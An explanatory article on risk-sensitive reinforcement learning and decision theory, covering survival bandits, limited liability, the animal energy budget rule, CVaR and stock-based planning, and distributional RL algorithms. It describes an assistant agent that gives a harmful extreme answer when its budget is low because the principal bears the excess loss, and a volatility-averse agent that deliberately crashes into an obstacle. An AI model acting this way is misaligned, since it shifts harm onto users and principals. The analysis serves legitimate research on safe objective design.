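With one round left, the assistant gives the extreme answer at any budget below 50, even though that answer carries by far the worst loss. Over long horizons, an assistant with a low budget instead asks for more detail, building up satisfaction until it has enough to give the moderate answer. The optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed still include the extreme answer at a horizon of 100 rounds and drop it by 200. Asking for more detail raises the chance of surviving a round by only 5 percentage points over the extreme answer, so the difference does not matter unless many rounds remain.

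They also generated a problem with ten actions and 41 possible payoffs, the whole numbers from −20 to 20. Each action can lead to four of these payoffs, chosen at random and given random probabilities, and the actions' average payoffs range from −12.02 to 8.11. The simulation compares the agent's expected return with that of a hypothetical agent that takes the action with the highest average payoff in every round, without risk of ruin. With a low budget and very few rounds, the constrained agent has the higher recorded return, because the record leaves out part of its losses. As the number of rounds grows, its return falls below the other agent's because it gives up reward to survive.

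The same pattern therefore appears with more than two actions. But this is one random problem in which the state is a single budget and the probabilities are known, and dynamic programming (the general form of backward induction) computes the exact policy. The results are also total returns, not the budgets at which the best of the ten actions changes, so they don't show how many switching points there are.

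### Who pays the rest of the loss

Chen's accounting does not clip losses. In the growth example, a fatal loss from state 1 is charged as the full 30 units plus 95 for the discounted failure value, whereas an agent with limited liability would record a loss of 1. Chen's agent in decline also gambles for a different reason. It is trying to postpone failure, while the coin player gambles even though the safe coin would certainly keep it in the game.

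Between full and limited liability lies an agent that bears a share s of the loss beyond its budget. A lost flip then costs it b + s·(10 − b). In the last round, the flip is better than the sure dollar when

b < (8 − 10s) / (1 − s)

In this one-round game, the switching point is 8 dollars when the agent bears none of the excess and 6 dollars when it bears half. If it bears 80% or more, it never flips, so bearing only part of the loss can be enough to make it cautious.

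The expected result can be much worse for whoever bears the excess losses than for the agent. In the three-round game, the agent's policy has an expected final wealth of 6.875 dollars and ends in ruin with probability 0.625. Each ruin leaves 9 dollars unpaid. For a person or company that has to cover this shortfall, the expected result is 1.25 dollars, compared with 4 if the agent had taken the sure dollar each time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat this difference in liability as a source of misalignment between the agent and the principal, the party it acts for.

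What is left after failure and the time available also interact in Zhang and colleagues' model, in which the agent fixes at the start what fraction of its wealth to risk in every round. The process stops if wealth falls to a set limit, and in their main case the agent is then left with a tenth of that limit. Without the limit, the best fraction is 0.10. With it, the best fraction first falls as the horizon lengthens, because there are more chances to fail. Somewhere beyond a few hundred rounds it starts to rise again, because failure is a one-off loss while growth accumulates over all the remaining rounds. It never returns to 0.10, and for an agent that starts with about 2.7 times the limit, it settles near 0.068.

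In the long run, that final fraction doesn't depend on how much wealth remains after failure. More time therefore doesn't always lead to more caution, even when failure is costly. Zhang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the resemblance to limited liability, since their model has no debt contract or creditor. When a principal is added to the survival bandit, someone does bear the unpaid loss.

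### What a designer can change

Raising the penalty for the bad outcome above the agent's budget changes nothing, because the agent cannot record a loss greater than its budget. If the extreme answer's worst payoff were −1,000 instead of −100, the assistant would still give that answer in the last round at any budget below 50.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative instead. They assume the principal sees outcomes but not actions, so it can attach a bonus only to an outcome. If two actions share no outcomes, a large enough bonus on one action's outcomes will make the agent choose that action and so avoid the other's outcomes. In the assistant example, only a request for more detail produces a neutral reaction. At a budget of 10 in the last round, a bonus of more than 8 on that reaction makes the assistant ask for more detail. This prevents the disaster but also steers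 the assistant away from the moderate answer, which has the highest average payoff for the user.

Judging by their own numbers, the principal could rule out the worst outcome at low budgets even without the option of asking for more detail, though they conclude otherwise. Only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, at a payoff of −20. A bonus of more than 20 on that outcome makes the moderate answer better than the extreme one, even though both can also satisfy the user. The two actions can therefore share outcomes, as long as the preferred action produces some outcome more often than each of its rivals does. However, the designer would then be rewarding the assistant for dissatisfying the user, which could encourage it to exploit the bonus in other ways.

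Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. By the paper's estimate, the extra rounds needed are roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability, so a small advantage calls for a much longer horizon. A longer horizon may also just delay the gamble. In a twelve-round coin game, the agent takes the sure dollar ten times, reaches $11 with two rounds left, and then flips. Similar delays occur in games of up to fifteen rounds. From sixteen rounds on, the sure income carries the agent past the budgets at which it would flip. An agent that always planned as if at least nine rounds remained would never need to flip, so extending the deadline after every round works better here than setting a later fixed deadline.

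Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, add a ruin-aversion term to the objective and estimate the value of each action by resampling the rewards the agent has already observed. In their numerical experiments, the resulting policies outperform earlier methods for survival bandits.

### The energy budget rule in animals

The energy budget rule, under which an animal seeks risk only when it expects too little food, comes from a model of a small bird in winter, which Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out step by step. The bird cannot feed at night and needs an energy reserve of at least R at dusk. Its reserve follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so its probability of surviving the night is

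f = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of falling below a value. Variation in the reserve lowers this probability when μ > R and raises it when μ < R, so the switching point is μ = R. As in the coin game, the severity of a failure doesn't matter, because a bird that misses the requirement by a wide margin is no more dead than one that just misses it.

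Lim and colleagues point out that the rule gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. They measure the strength by the difference in survival probability between a variable food source and a constant one with the same mean. With a requirement of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.33, a bird with an expected reserve of 1.1 lowers its chance of survival by about 38 percentage points if it picks the variable source. At an expected reserve of 1.5 the difference is about 6 points, and at 2.3 it is practically zero. Below the requirement, the variable source raises the chance of survival instead, but by very little if the bird is almost certain to starve. Animals should therefore show clear preferences close to the requirement and be nearly indifferent far above or below it.

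The time left also matters for birds. Lim and colleagues describe models in which a bird can starve during the day as well as at night. If its reserves are dangerously low and dusk is many hours away, the bird should avoid risk even if it expects to miss the overnight requirement, because a bad run could kill it before evening. As dusk approaches, the overnight requirement matters more and gambling becomes the better choice. The coin player also shifts toward gambling as its rounds run out.

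Early evidence came from yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds that avoided a variable feeder when they had plenty of energy and preferred it when they were short of energy. Later results have been mixed. Of 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets, Lim and colleagues count 10 that support the original rule and 8 that found consistent risk aversion. Their revision can fit more of these results, but it makes the theory harder to refute because, far from the requirement, it allows caution, gambling or indifference.

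Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) conclude that their results from mice falsify the original budget rule, provided that a hungry mouse counts as having a negative budget. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, they offered mice one lever that always gave a small amount of sugar solution and another that gave eight times as much in one-eighth of the trials. Mice with free access to food and water chose both levers equally often. After going without food or water, they preferred the safe lever, but the preference faded during the session as they drank their fill. A hungry mouse may not have a negative budget, because the rule concerns an expected shortfall that would be fatal, and a mouse can be hungry without facing one.

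Ants that had gone without food for four days were cautious too. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) reports that 58 of 64 ants chose a feeder with a constant sugar concentration over one that alternated between weak and strong solutions with the same average. In a further experiment, ants showed no preference when the constant concentration equalled the geometric mean of the other two. This fits a perceptual explanation in which ants judge sweetness by ratios, which doesn't require a starvation threshold. The experiments had no comparison group of well-fed ants. Ants also share food within a colony, so a single worker's bad luck is rarely fatal.

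Rats came somewhat closer to the budget rule. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) found that four rats spent less time at a variable food source when travel between sources was quick, but showed no preference when travel was slow and food was therefore scarcer. The rule predicts this greater tolerance of risk in a poorer environment, although Garcia and Wikenheiser describe the result as contrary to it. However, the rats did not become risk-seeking, and they were in no danger of starving because they received extra food outside the task.

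People seem to avoid ruin even when the payoffs give them no extra reason to. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (Korn and Bach, 2015), 22 participants chose between two imaginary foraging grounds for one to three days, starting with 1 or 2 energy points and losing one each day. Reaching zero meant starvation, which paid nothing but carried no further penalty. The expected payoff already accounted for this, so a risk-neutral player could have ignored the probability of starvation. The model that best explained the choices still included a separate weight for that probability, and most participants weighted it more heavily when the task described it as starvation than when it presented the same odds as a casino lottery.

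## How does a risk-sensitive objective make past rewards matter?

The agents in Chen's model and in the coin game maximise the expected sum of their rewards, so past rewards affect their choices only through the remaining reserve or budget. If two runs reach the same state with the same time left but different past rewards, a risk-neutral agent has no reason to act differently in them, but a risk-sensitive agent may.

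Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal chance, and both rewards lead to the same state. It then chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal chance. There is no budget, no failure state and no discounting. The gamble gives 6 on average, so a risk-neutral agent always gambles.

Now suppose the agent wants a total of at least 12. After a 0, it can reach 12 only by winning the gamble. After a 10, the sure 5 is enough, and a losing gamble would miss the target. An agent that gambles only after the 0 succeeds with probability 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·1 = 0.75. A policy that ignores the first reward has to gamble with the same probability q in both cases, so it succeeds with probability 0.5·0.5q + 0.5·(1 − 0.5q) = 0.5 for any q, and the agent needs a record of the reward it has already received to do better.

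### Five ways to score a distribution of returns

Write G for the return and F⁻¹(u) for its quantile function, the value that a fraction u of returns do not exceed. The agent then maximises one of these quantities:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean-variance | E[G] − λ·Var(G) |
| Entropic risk measure | −(1/λ)·ln E[e^(−λG)] |
| CVaR at level α | (1/α)·∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du |
| Spectral risk measure | ∫₀¹ φ(u)·F⁻¹(u) du |
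| Probability of reaching a target ρ | P(G ≥ ρ) |

Mean-variance subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean return, and it penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. The entropic risk measure gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight as λ grows, approaches the mean as λ approaches 0, and favours spread if λ is negative. CVaR averages the worst fraction α of returns, so it equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. A spectral risk measure averages all returns with weights φ(u) that integrate to 1 and never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. CVaR is the special case with weight 1/α for u up to α and zero beyond it.

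The example has four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 0.5 | P(G ≥ 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 5 | 5, 15 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 11 | 61 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0 (¼), 12 (¼), 15 (½) | 10.5 | 38.25 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 5 (½), 10 (¼), 22 (¼) | 10.5 | 48.25 | 5 | 0.25 |

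Gambling only after the 0 has the best CVaR and the best chance of reaching the target. It is also best under mean-variance if λ is between about 0.022 and 0.038.

The entropic measure is an exception because e^(−λ(r + X)) = e^(−λr)·e^(−λX), so a first reward of r multiplies the score of every later option X by the same factor and cannot change their order. The agent gambles after either reward if λ is below about 0.057 and after neither if λ is above it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that, without discounting, exponential utilities are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimise without a record of past rewards. With discounting, a reward t steps into the run counts γ^t times as much, so the agent acts as if its λ had shrunk to λγ^t. Its choices then depend on the time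 elapsed, though still not on what it has earned, and it becomes closer to risk-neutral as the run goes on.

### Risk measured once or at every step

Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. Iterated risk applies it again at every step, to the value of what comes next. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, set out both versions for a family of measures that includes CVaR and the entropic measure. In the iterated version, which they call dynamic, the Bellman equation keeps its usual shape, with the risk measure in place of the expectation:

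V(s) = max { r(s, a) + CVaR_α[V(s′)] }

where the maximum runs over the actions a. No record of past rewards is necessary, because each decision looks only ahead.

The two versions lead to different choices in the example. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes have a payoff of 0, so the iterated agent takes the sure 5 after either first reward. The static agent gambles after a first reward of 0, because this raises the average of the worst half of all runs from 5 to 6.

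If the static agent received a 0 and then recalculated CVaR for only the remaining decision, it would also prefer the sure 5. The original plan is therefore optimal only if the agent sticks to it, a problem known as time inconsistency. If it does, someone who looked only at the second decision would see a risk-averse agent turn down a sure 5 for a gamble with a worse CVaR.

Iterated risk avoids this inconsistency, but its score is harder to interpret. Over ten fair coin flips, iterated CVaR at level 0.5 keeps only the worse half at every flip, so its score depends on a single path out of 1,024. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that iterated measures often produce overly conservative behaviour for similar reasons. For the undiscounted entropic measure, the static and iterated versions coincide.

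### How the agent carries its target along

A static CVaR agent needs some memory, but it doesn't need the whole history. The argument starts from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α)·E[(b − G)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so that (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall of the return from an auxiliary target b. Raising b by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the expected shortfall by the same amount times the probability that the return is below b. Raising b therefore pays until that probability reaches α. At that point, the expected shortfall is α times the gap between b and the average of the worst returns, so the expression in braces equals that average.

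The agent has to maximise over policies π as well as over b, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference:

max over π of CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α)·min over π of E[(b − G)⁺] }

The inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for a fixed b. The outer problem is to search over b, which is a single number.

The inner problem minimises an ordinary expectation, but the shortfall depends on the whole return. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott solved this by adding a running record to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues call it the stock and update it as

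c′ = (c + r)/γ

where c is the stock before reward r and c′ the stock after it. If the stock starts at −b, it measures how far the agent is from its target. The division by γ converts this distance into the value of rewards one step later. With γ = 0.9, for example, a gap of 9 becomes a gap of 10, because later rewards count for less and the agent needs more of them to close it.

Applying the update t times gives c₀ + G₀ = γ^t·(c_t + G_t), where G_t is the return from step t onwards. The final shortfall is therefore γ^t times the shortfall measured from the current stock. That factor is the same for every action, so the agent can choose using only the state and the stock.

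The example has no discounting, so the remaining target x is b minus the first reward. The sure 5 leaves an expected shortfall of (x − 5)⁺, and the gamble leaves ½·x⁺ + ½·(x − 12)⁺. The sure 5 is better if x is between 0 and 10, and the gamble is better if x is above 10.

For α = 0.5, a target of 10 gives an expected shortfall of 2.5 and a score of 10 − 2·2.5 = 5. A target of 12 gives a shortfall of 3 and a score of 6, which is the maximum, and a target of 20 gives a score of only 1. The same calculation for other levels gives:

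| α | Best target b | After a 0 | After a 10 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | Sure 5 | Either | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12 to 15 | Gamble | Sure 5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 15 | Gamble | Sure 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 22 or more | Gamble | Gamble | 11 |

The rule for the second decision is the same in every row. A different α only changes the target with which the agent starts.

The method extends beyond CVaR. Wang and colleagues write each measure in their family as the maximum over b of b + E[u(G − b)], where the function u determines the measure. They solve the static version with the same kind of record. A mixture of several CVaRs, which is a spectral measure, has one auxiliary target for each CVaR, but without discounting, one running total is enough for all the targets.

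An agent needs more experience to learn when its objective depends on rarer outcomes. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Yuanlong Chen, 2026) studies an algorithm that plans with a remaining target while it learns the transition probabilities. Over K episodes, its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as √(SAK/α), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and α is the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent optimises. So an agent that optimises the worst 1% of outcomes needs about ten times as many episodes as one that optimises the worst 10% to reach the same average loss per episode. The estimate applies once K is large, and no algorithm can improve on this growth rate by more than logarithmic factors.

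### A switching point without a failure state

The rule in the example switches at a remaining target of 10, although nothing in the environment can fail. At α = 0.5 the agent gambles when it is behind and plays safe when it is ahead, much like an agent with limited liability. It does so for a different reason, since it bears its losses in full and has no further rounds to survive for.

A CVaR agent becomes risk-neutral once it falls far enough behind its target. If the remaining target is out of reach whatever happens, every extra unit of return reduces the shortfall by one unit, so minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected return. In the example, this happens at a remaining target of 12 or more, although the agent already prefers the gamble above 10. If the agent is so far ahead that even the worst possible future return would keep it above its target, every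 action has a shortfall of zero and the agent is indifferent among them. Muni and colleagues prove both results for bounded rewards.

In a discounted problem without a last step, almost every run eventually reaches one of these extremes. By the identity above, c_t + G_t equals the final surplus or shortfall divided by γ^t, so it grows without limit unless the return hits the target exactly. Since future returns are bounded, the stock c_t must grow with it. Early luck therefore determines the agent's later attitude to risk. Late events barely affect a discounted return, but they may do as much damage in the world as early ones, and an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid them. Adding some weight on the mean would give the agent a reason. The result is again a spectral risk measure, and it gives every outcome some weight.

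Stock also makes Chen's model harder to interpret. In that model, the reward is the change in the reserve, so the reserve equals its starting level plus all the rewards so far. Without discounting, the reserve and the stock differ only by a constant. If the agent switches at a certain reserve, the switch alone doesn't show whether the failure boundary or a risk-sensitive objective caused it. One way to tell is to give the agent a bonus that counts as reward but leaves the reserve unchanged. The bonus would move the switching point of an agent that tracks its stock, but it should not move a risk-neutral agent's.

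### Why a remembered risk level is not enough

Stock can take any value in a wide range, which makes planning expensive, and many researchers preferred a different record. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that keeps track of the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1. It relies on the dual form of CVaR, which is the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α. The reweighting can proceed one step at a time:

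CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′)·ξ(s′)·CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(G from s′)

The factors ξ(s′) average to 1, and each next state s′ receives its own risk level, α·ξ(s′). This decomposition is exact for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Chow and colleagues also used it to look for the best policy, by choosing the best action for every state and risk level inside the minimisation. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can give the wrong answer, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels.

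For example, a fair coin sends the agent either to room A, where it receives 10, or to room B, where it chooses between a sure 4 and another flip for 0 or 20. At α = 0.5, choosing the sure 4 gives a CVaR of 4. Choosing the flip gives a CVaR of 5, the highest any policy can achieve, because the worst half of outcomes is split equally between 0 and 10.

In the decomposition, let y be the risk level in room B, which leaves 1 − y for room A. Room A contributes 10·(1 − y). Room B contributes 4y with the sure payment and 20·(y − 0.5)⁺ with the flip. Taking the better action for each y and then minimising over y gives a value of 6.25 at y = 0.625, but no policy can earn that much.

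The error arises because the decomposition chooses the action after the reweighting y, when the action should be fixed first. If the agent is committed to the sure 4, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on room B (y = 1). If it is committed to the flip, the worst reweighting splits the weight equally (y = 0.5). But the decomposition lets the agent flip at y = 1, scoring 10, and take the sure 4 at y = 0.5, scoring 7, so neither action is evaluated at its own worst case. Both actions score 6.25 at y = 0.625, so the algorithm may choose the sure 4, whose true CVaR is 4.

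*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) turns this diagnosis into a general condition. For a given policy, the computed value is correct only if some worst reweighting of whole runs can be split into risk levels at which the policy would have taken the actions in those runs. Otherwise the decomposition overestimates the policy's CVaR.

They also proved that sometimes no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting level. In an example they analyse from Hau and colleagues, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion. This isn't necessary with stock, since one rule covered every α in the two-reward example once the agent had the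 right starting target. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect methods based on stock.

### Feedback before the end of the run

Stock-based planning has its own practical weakness. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent's only reward is a penalty at the end of the run, equal to its shortfall, so a learner has little information about which of its actions helped. If the run never ends, the penalty never arrives. Muni and colleagues show that the Bellman equation then has only one solution among bounded value functions, the kind that learning algorithms normally work with, and it is useless because it assigns zero to every state.

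Their remedy, reward redistribution, pays the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall:

r̃ = min(0, c + r) − min(0, c)

Because min(0, c + r) equals γ·min(0, c′), consecutive terms cancel when the agent adds up its discounted rewards. The sum is minus the final shortfall plus a constant that depends only on the starting stock, so the best policy is unchanged. In the two-reward example with b = 12, a first reward of 10 now earns the agent 10 immediately, and the sure 5 earns another 2 because only 2 units of shortfall are left. The older scheme would have given the agent only a final penalty of zero in this run.

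The new Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point. One observed transition can update the values for every stock level, because the agent can calculate how each level would have changed. A single training run therefore covers all risk levels, and the outer search over b then finds the right starting target.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, where the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. As α fell, the learned policies entered fewer craters, and at small α they had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Tabular Q-learning closely matched exact planning except when α was between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. Its results varied more in that range, even though the problem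 was small.

### A target as an ordinary reward

The probability of reaching a target is even easier to turn into a standard problem. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) adds the remaining target to the state and subtracts each reward from that target. The agent receives 1 when the remaining target reaches zero and 0 at every other step. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's failure signal, the expected sum is a probability, in this case of success, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

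In the two-reward example, the target-seeking agent prefers the sure 5 if it needs at most 5 more, and the gamble if it needs more than 5 but at most 12. The CVaR agent switches to the gamble at 10. With 8 still to earn, the target-seeking agent gambles, because it gets no credit for falling just short of its target, while the CVaR agent takes the sure 5.

Farhi applies the method to a driver who wants to cross a road network before a deadline, so the remaining time takes the place of the remaining target. The network is a 5-by-5 grid of junctions, and each link has an average travel time between 1 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. After 20 million episodes of Q-learning, the policy goes down from the central junction when less than about 17 units of time remain, and right when more remain. Farhi interprets this as a change from a shorter but riskier route to a longer and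 more reliable one.

That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Each link takes about 3 units on average, so the four-link trip from the centre to the destination should usually take well under 17. If both routes are almost certain to arrive in time, their values hardly differ, and small learning errors could decide which move looks better.

The experiments also use a discount factor of 0.99, which doesn't fit the objective exactly. With discounting, the remaining target should grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, as the stock does, and the probability should not shrink. Farhi's update instead shrinks the probability and doesn't scale up the target. An eight-link trip that is certain to arrive on time therefore scores 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92 instead of 1, so the policy slightly favours routes with fewer links.

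Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a further difficulty with target probabilities when a discounted process has no deadline. In their example, an agent maximises the probability that its return is above zero. At each step it can wait or collect a reward of 1, which ends the process. Any positive return counts as success, so collecting later is as good as collecting now. Waiting one more step therefore always looks optimal, and an agent that keeps waiting never collects the reward. Dynamic programming is guaranteed to work for this objective only if the number of steps is limited. For CVaR, they prove a guarantee in the discounted case as well, and they have trained neural agents on the same principle.

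### When more risk aversion leads into the obstacle

It is tempting to treat λ or α as a safety dial. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, give an example in which the dial behaves differently. Their objective is neither static nor iterated risk. It subtracts a penalty for how much the reward at each time step varies between runs:

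E[G] − β·E[ Σ (r_t − r̄_t)² ]

where r̄_t is the average reward at step t among the runs still in progress, and β sets the aversion to volatility. The total return can be perfectly predictable and still incur a penalty if its timing is not.

The agent moves on a grid, where reaching the goal gives a reward of +35, hitting an obstacle gives −35, and either ends the episode. Every other step gives −1, an episode lasts at most 35 steps, and 8% of moves are random. At low β, the agent takes a shortest path through a narrow corridor between obstacles. One would expect a more risk-averse agent to take a longer route that stays farther from the obstacles.

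At intermediate β, the agent still goes through the corridor but then makes a couple of unnecessary moves before entering the goal. Random moves delay many runs, so a reward of 35 at the fourth step would be an outlier, whereas most runs can reach the goal by the sixth step. The agent gives up some reward by taking the extra steps to make the timing of its reward more predictable, even though it has already taken the dangerous route.

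At very high β, the agent heads straight for an obstacle. Crashing at once gives a similar loss to the safest-looking alternative, wandering near the edge of the grid until time runs out, but with less uncertainty. Wandering for 35 steps with a penalty of 1 each gives a loss of 35, and a random move could still push the agent into an obstacle. Cacciamani and colleagues consider crashing reasonable, given the objective. They also tried a version that penalises large gains less. At some high values of β, the agent took the expected detour to the goal, but at the highest values it still headed into the obstacle.

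The dive depends on the penalties that the designer chose. Chen's agent in decline, which is risk-neutral, also does better to fail early if failure is penalized less than continuing to lose. In the grid, a crash is penalized no more than an uneventful but unsuccessful episode, so the rewards don't make it the outcome to avoid. If hitting the obstacle represents a collision with a person, a designer who raises β to correct a risky policy may end up with an agent that collides on purpose.

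## What happens when the state has many dimensions?

In Chen's model and the coin game, one number describes how close the agent is to ruin. But most machines and companies can fail in more than one way. A drone can run out of charge or overheat, and how much risk it can safely take depends on both its charge and its temperature.

### From a switching point to a switching surface

Suppose an agent has two reserves, each with 1,000 possible levels, and fails when either runs out. The risky action can remove 30 units from either reserve, so a single loss can be fatal whenever at least one reserve is at 30 or below. On a plot with one reserve on each axis, these states form an L along the axes. The switching point at 30 with one reserve becomes a line with a corner with two, and a surface with three or more.

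The L only illustrates the geometry, because nobody has found the best policy for this problem. Even in one dimension, the states where a loss is fatal need not match the states where the agent is cautious. In Chen's growth example, an agent with a failure value of 0 would gamble in state 1. In two dimensions, an agent with 31 units of each reserve survives any single loss, but it might still prefer to build up a margin before gambling. The shape of the fatal region also depends on the rule for failure. If the agent could move units freely between its reserves and failed only when the total ran out, the region would be a triangle below the diagonal where the reserves add up to 30.

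Researchers in insurance mathematics have solved problems of this kind. *A multidimensional problem of optimal dividends with irreversible switching* (2018) considers several associated insurance companies that pay dividends out of their reserves. The numerical method uses a grid of all combinations of reserves and divides it into regions where the best choice is to pay, to wait or to make an irreversible switch. The boundaries between these regions are called switching surfaces.

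A grid works only for a few dimensions, because 1,000 levels in each of d dimensions make 1000^d states. The table also shows how many training episodes it would take to start 500 times in every state, as Chen's learner did on average:

| Reserves | States | States within one loss of failure | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 5.9% | 500 million |
| 3 | 1 billion | 8.7% | 500 billion |
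| 8 | 10²⁴ | 21.6% | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The third column is 1 − 0.97^d. It passes one half at 23 reserves, so in a system with many ways to fail, most states can lie close to some failure. The column counts all states equally, though, and an agent may spend little time in the states close to failure.

Neural networks can replace such grids. In optimal stopping problems, the only decision is when to take an irreversible step, such as exercising a financial option. In *Solving high-dimensional optimal stopping problems using deep learning*, Becker, Cheridito and colleagues (2019) computed exercise strategies for options in up to 5,000 dimensions.

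A network can represent the boundary between stopping and waiting either directly or through estimated values. *Neural Optimal Stopping Boundary* (2022) trains a network to output the boundary. To make training easier, it replaces the sharp boundary with a fuzzy zone where the agent stops with a probability that depends on its distance from the boundary. In *Deep Learning for the Multiple Optimal Stopping Problem*, Laurière and Talbi (2025) instead train the network to estimate values, then compare them to find the boundary. Most of the methods below also use values, so errors in those values can move the boundary.

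### How a network learns a distribution of returns

A risk-sensitive agent needs to estimate the distribution of its returns, not only their average. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a widely used algorithm for doing this. It extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for learning Q-values with a neural network.

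For each state and action, the QR-DQN network outputs N numbers, θ₁ to θ_N, each representing 1/N of the probability. θᵢ estimates the return at the midpoint of its share, τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). With N = 4, the network estimates the returns at the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% points of the distribution. An earlier algorithm, C51, fixed a list of possible returns and learned their probabilities, so its designer had to know the range of returns in advance.

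Learning from one transition takes four steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The algorithm selects the best next action a*. For a risk-neutral agent, this is the action whose N estimates have the highest average.
3. Each estimate for a* becomes a target, r + γ·θⱼ(s′, a*).
4. The algorithm compares every θᵢ(s, a) with every target and adjusts the network to reduce the quantile loss.

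If u is the target minus the estimate, the quantile loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0

For τ = 0.1, a target above the estimate raises it by a step proportional to 0.1, and a target below lowers it by a step proportional to 0.9. These steps balance on average when one target in ten lies below the estimate, which makes it the 10% quantile. Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed loss that is quadratic near zero. With it, their median score on a set of Atari video games was 33% higher than C51's.

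For a fixed policy, repeated updates provably converge to a single set of estimates. The proof treats every state and action separately, so it doesn't cover a network in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

CVaR is easy to compute from the estimates because it is the average of the lowest ones. With N = 4, for example, the CVaR at level 0.5 is the average of the two lowest.

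### Where the risk measure enters

To make such an algorithm risk-sensitive, a designer has to change how it chooses actions both when the agent acts and when the algorithm selects a* for the learning target. If only the rule for acting changed, the network would learn the returns of an agent that becomes risk-neutral after one step.

Théate and Ernst (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made both changes and kept the rest of their algorithm the same. They scored each action by the average of its expected return and the 10% quantile of its return, and tested the agent on three 3 by 3 grids. In one grid, the agent chooses between a goal with a reward of about 0.3 and a goal that gives about 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. DQN chose the second goal, with a mean return of 0.3 and a 10% quantile of −1.25. The risk-sensitive agent chose the first,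 with a mean of 0.1 and a 10% quantile of −0.13.

This agent has no record of past rewards, so it judges each decision only by future returns. Moghimi and Ku point out in *Beyond CVaR* (2025) that applying a fixed risk measure this way optimises neither static nor iterated risk.

### A network that takes its stock as an input

DηN (Deep η-Networks) is the neural agent that Ávila Pires and colleagues built on their theory of stock. It resembles QR-DQN, but its network takes the stock c as an extra input. One part of the network processes an image of the environment, a separate layer processes c, and the network adds the two results before computing the quantiles for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest average of f(c + G), where G is the return still to come and f depends on the objective. The learning target uses the same rule.

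For CVaR, f(x) is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so an action's score is minus its expected shortfall from the target.

The network has to learn good actions for many stocks, including some the agent would seldom reach by itself. In the grid experiments, each training episode therefore began with a random stock between −10 and 10. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe this randomization as essential. The network had 128 quantiles per action and trained for about 2 million steps.

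The first experiment tested whether the agent could produce a return on request. On a 4 by 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, the requested returns were between −8 and 7, and the average error was at most 0.15. In another test, with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent produced returns as small as 0.06 by waiting before it collected its reward.

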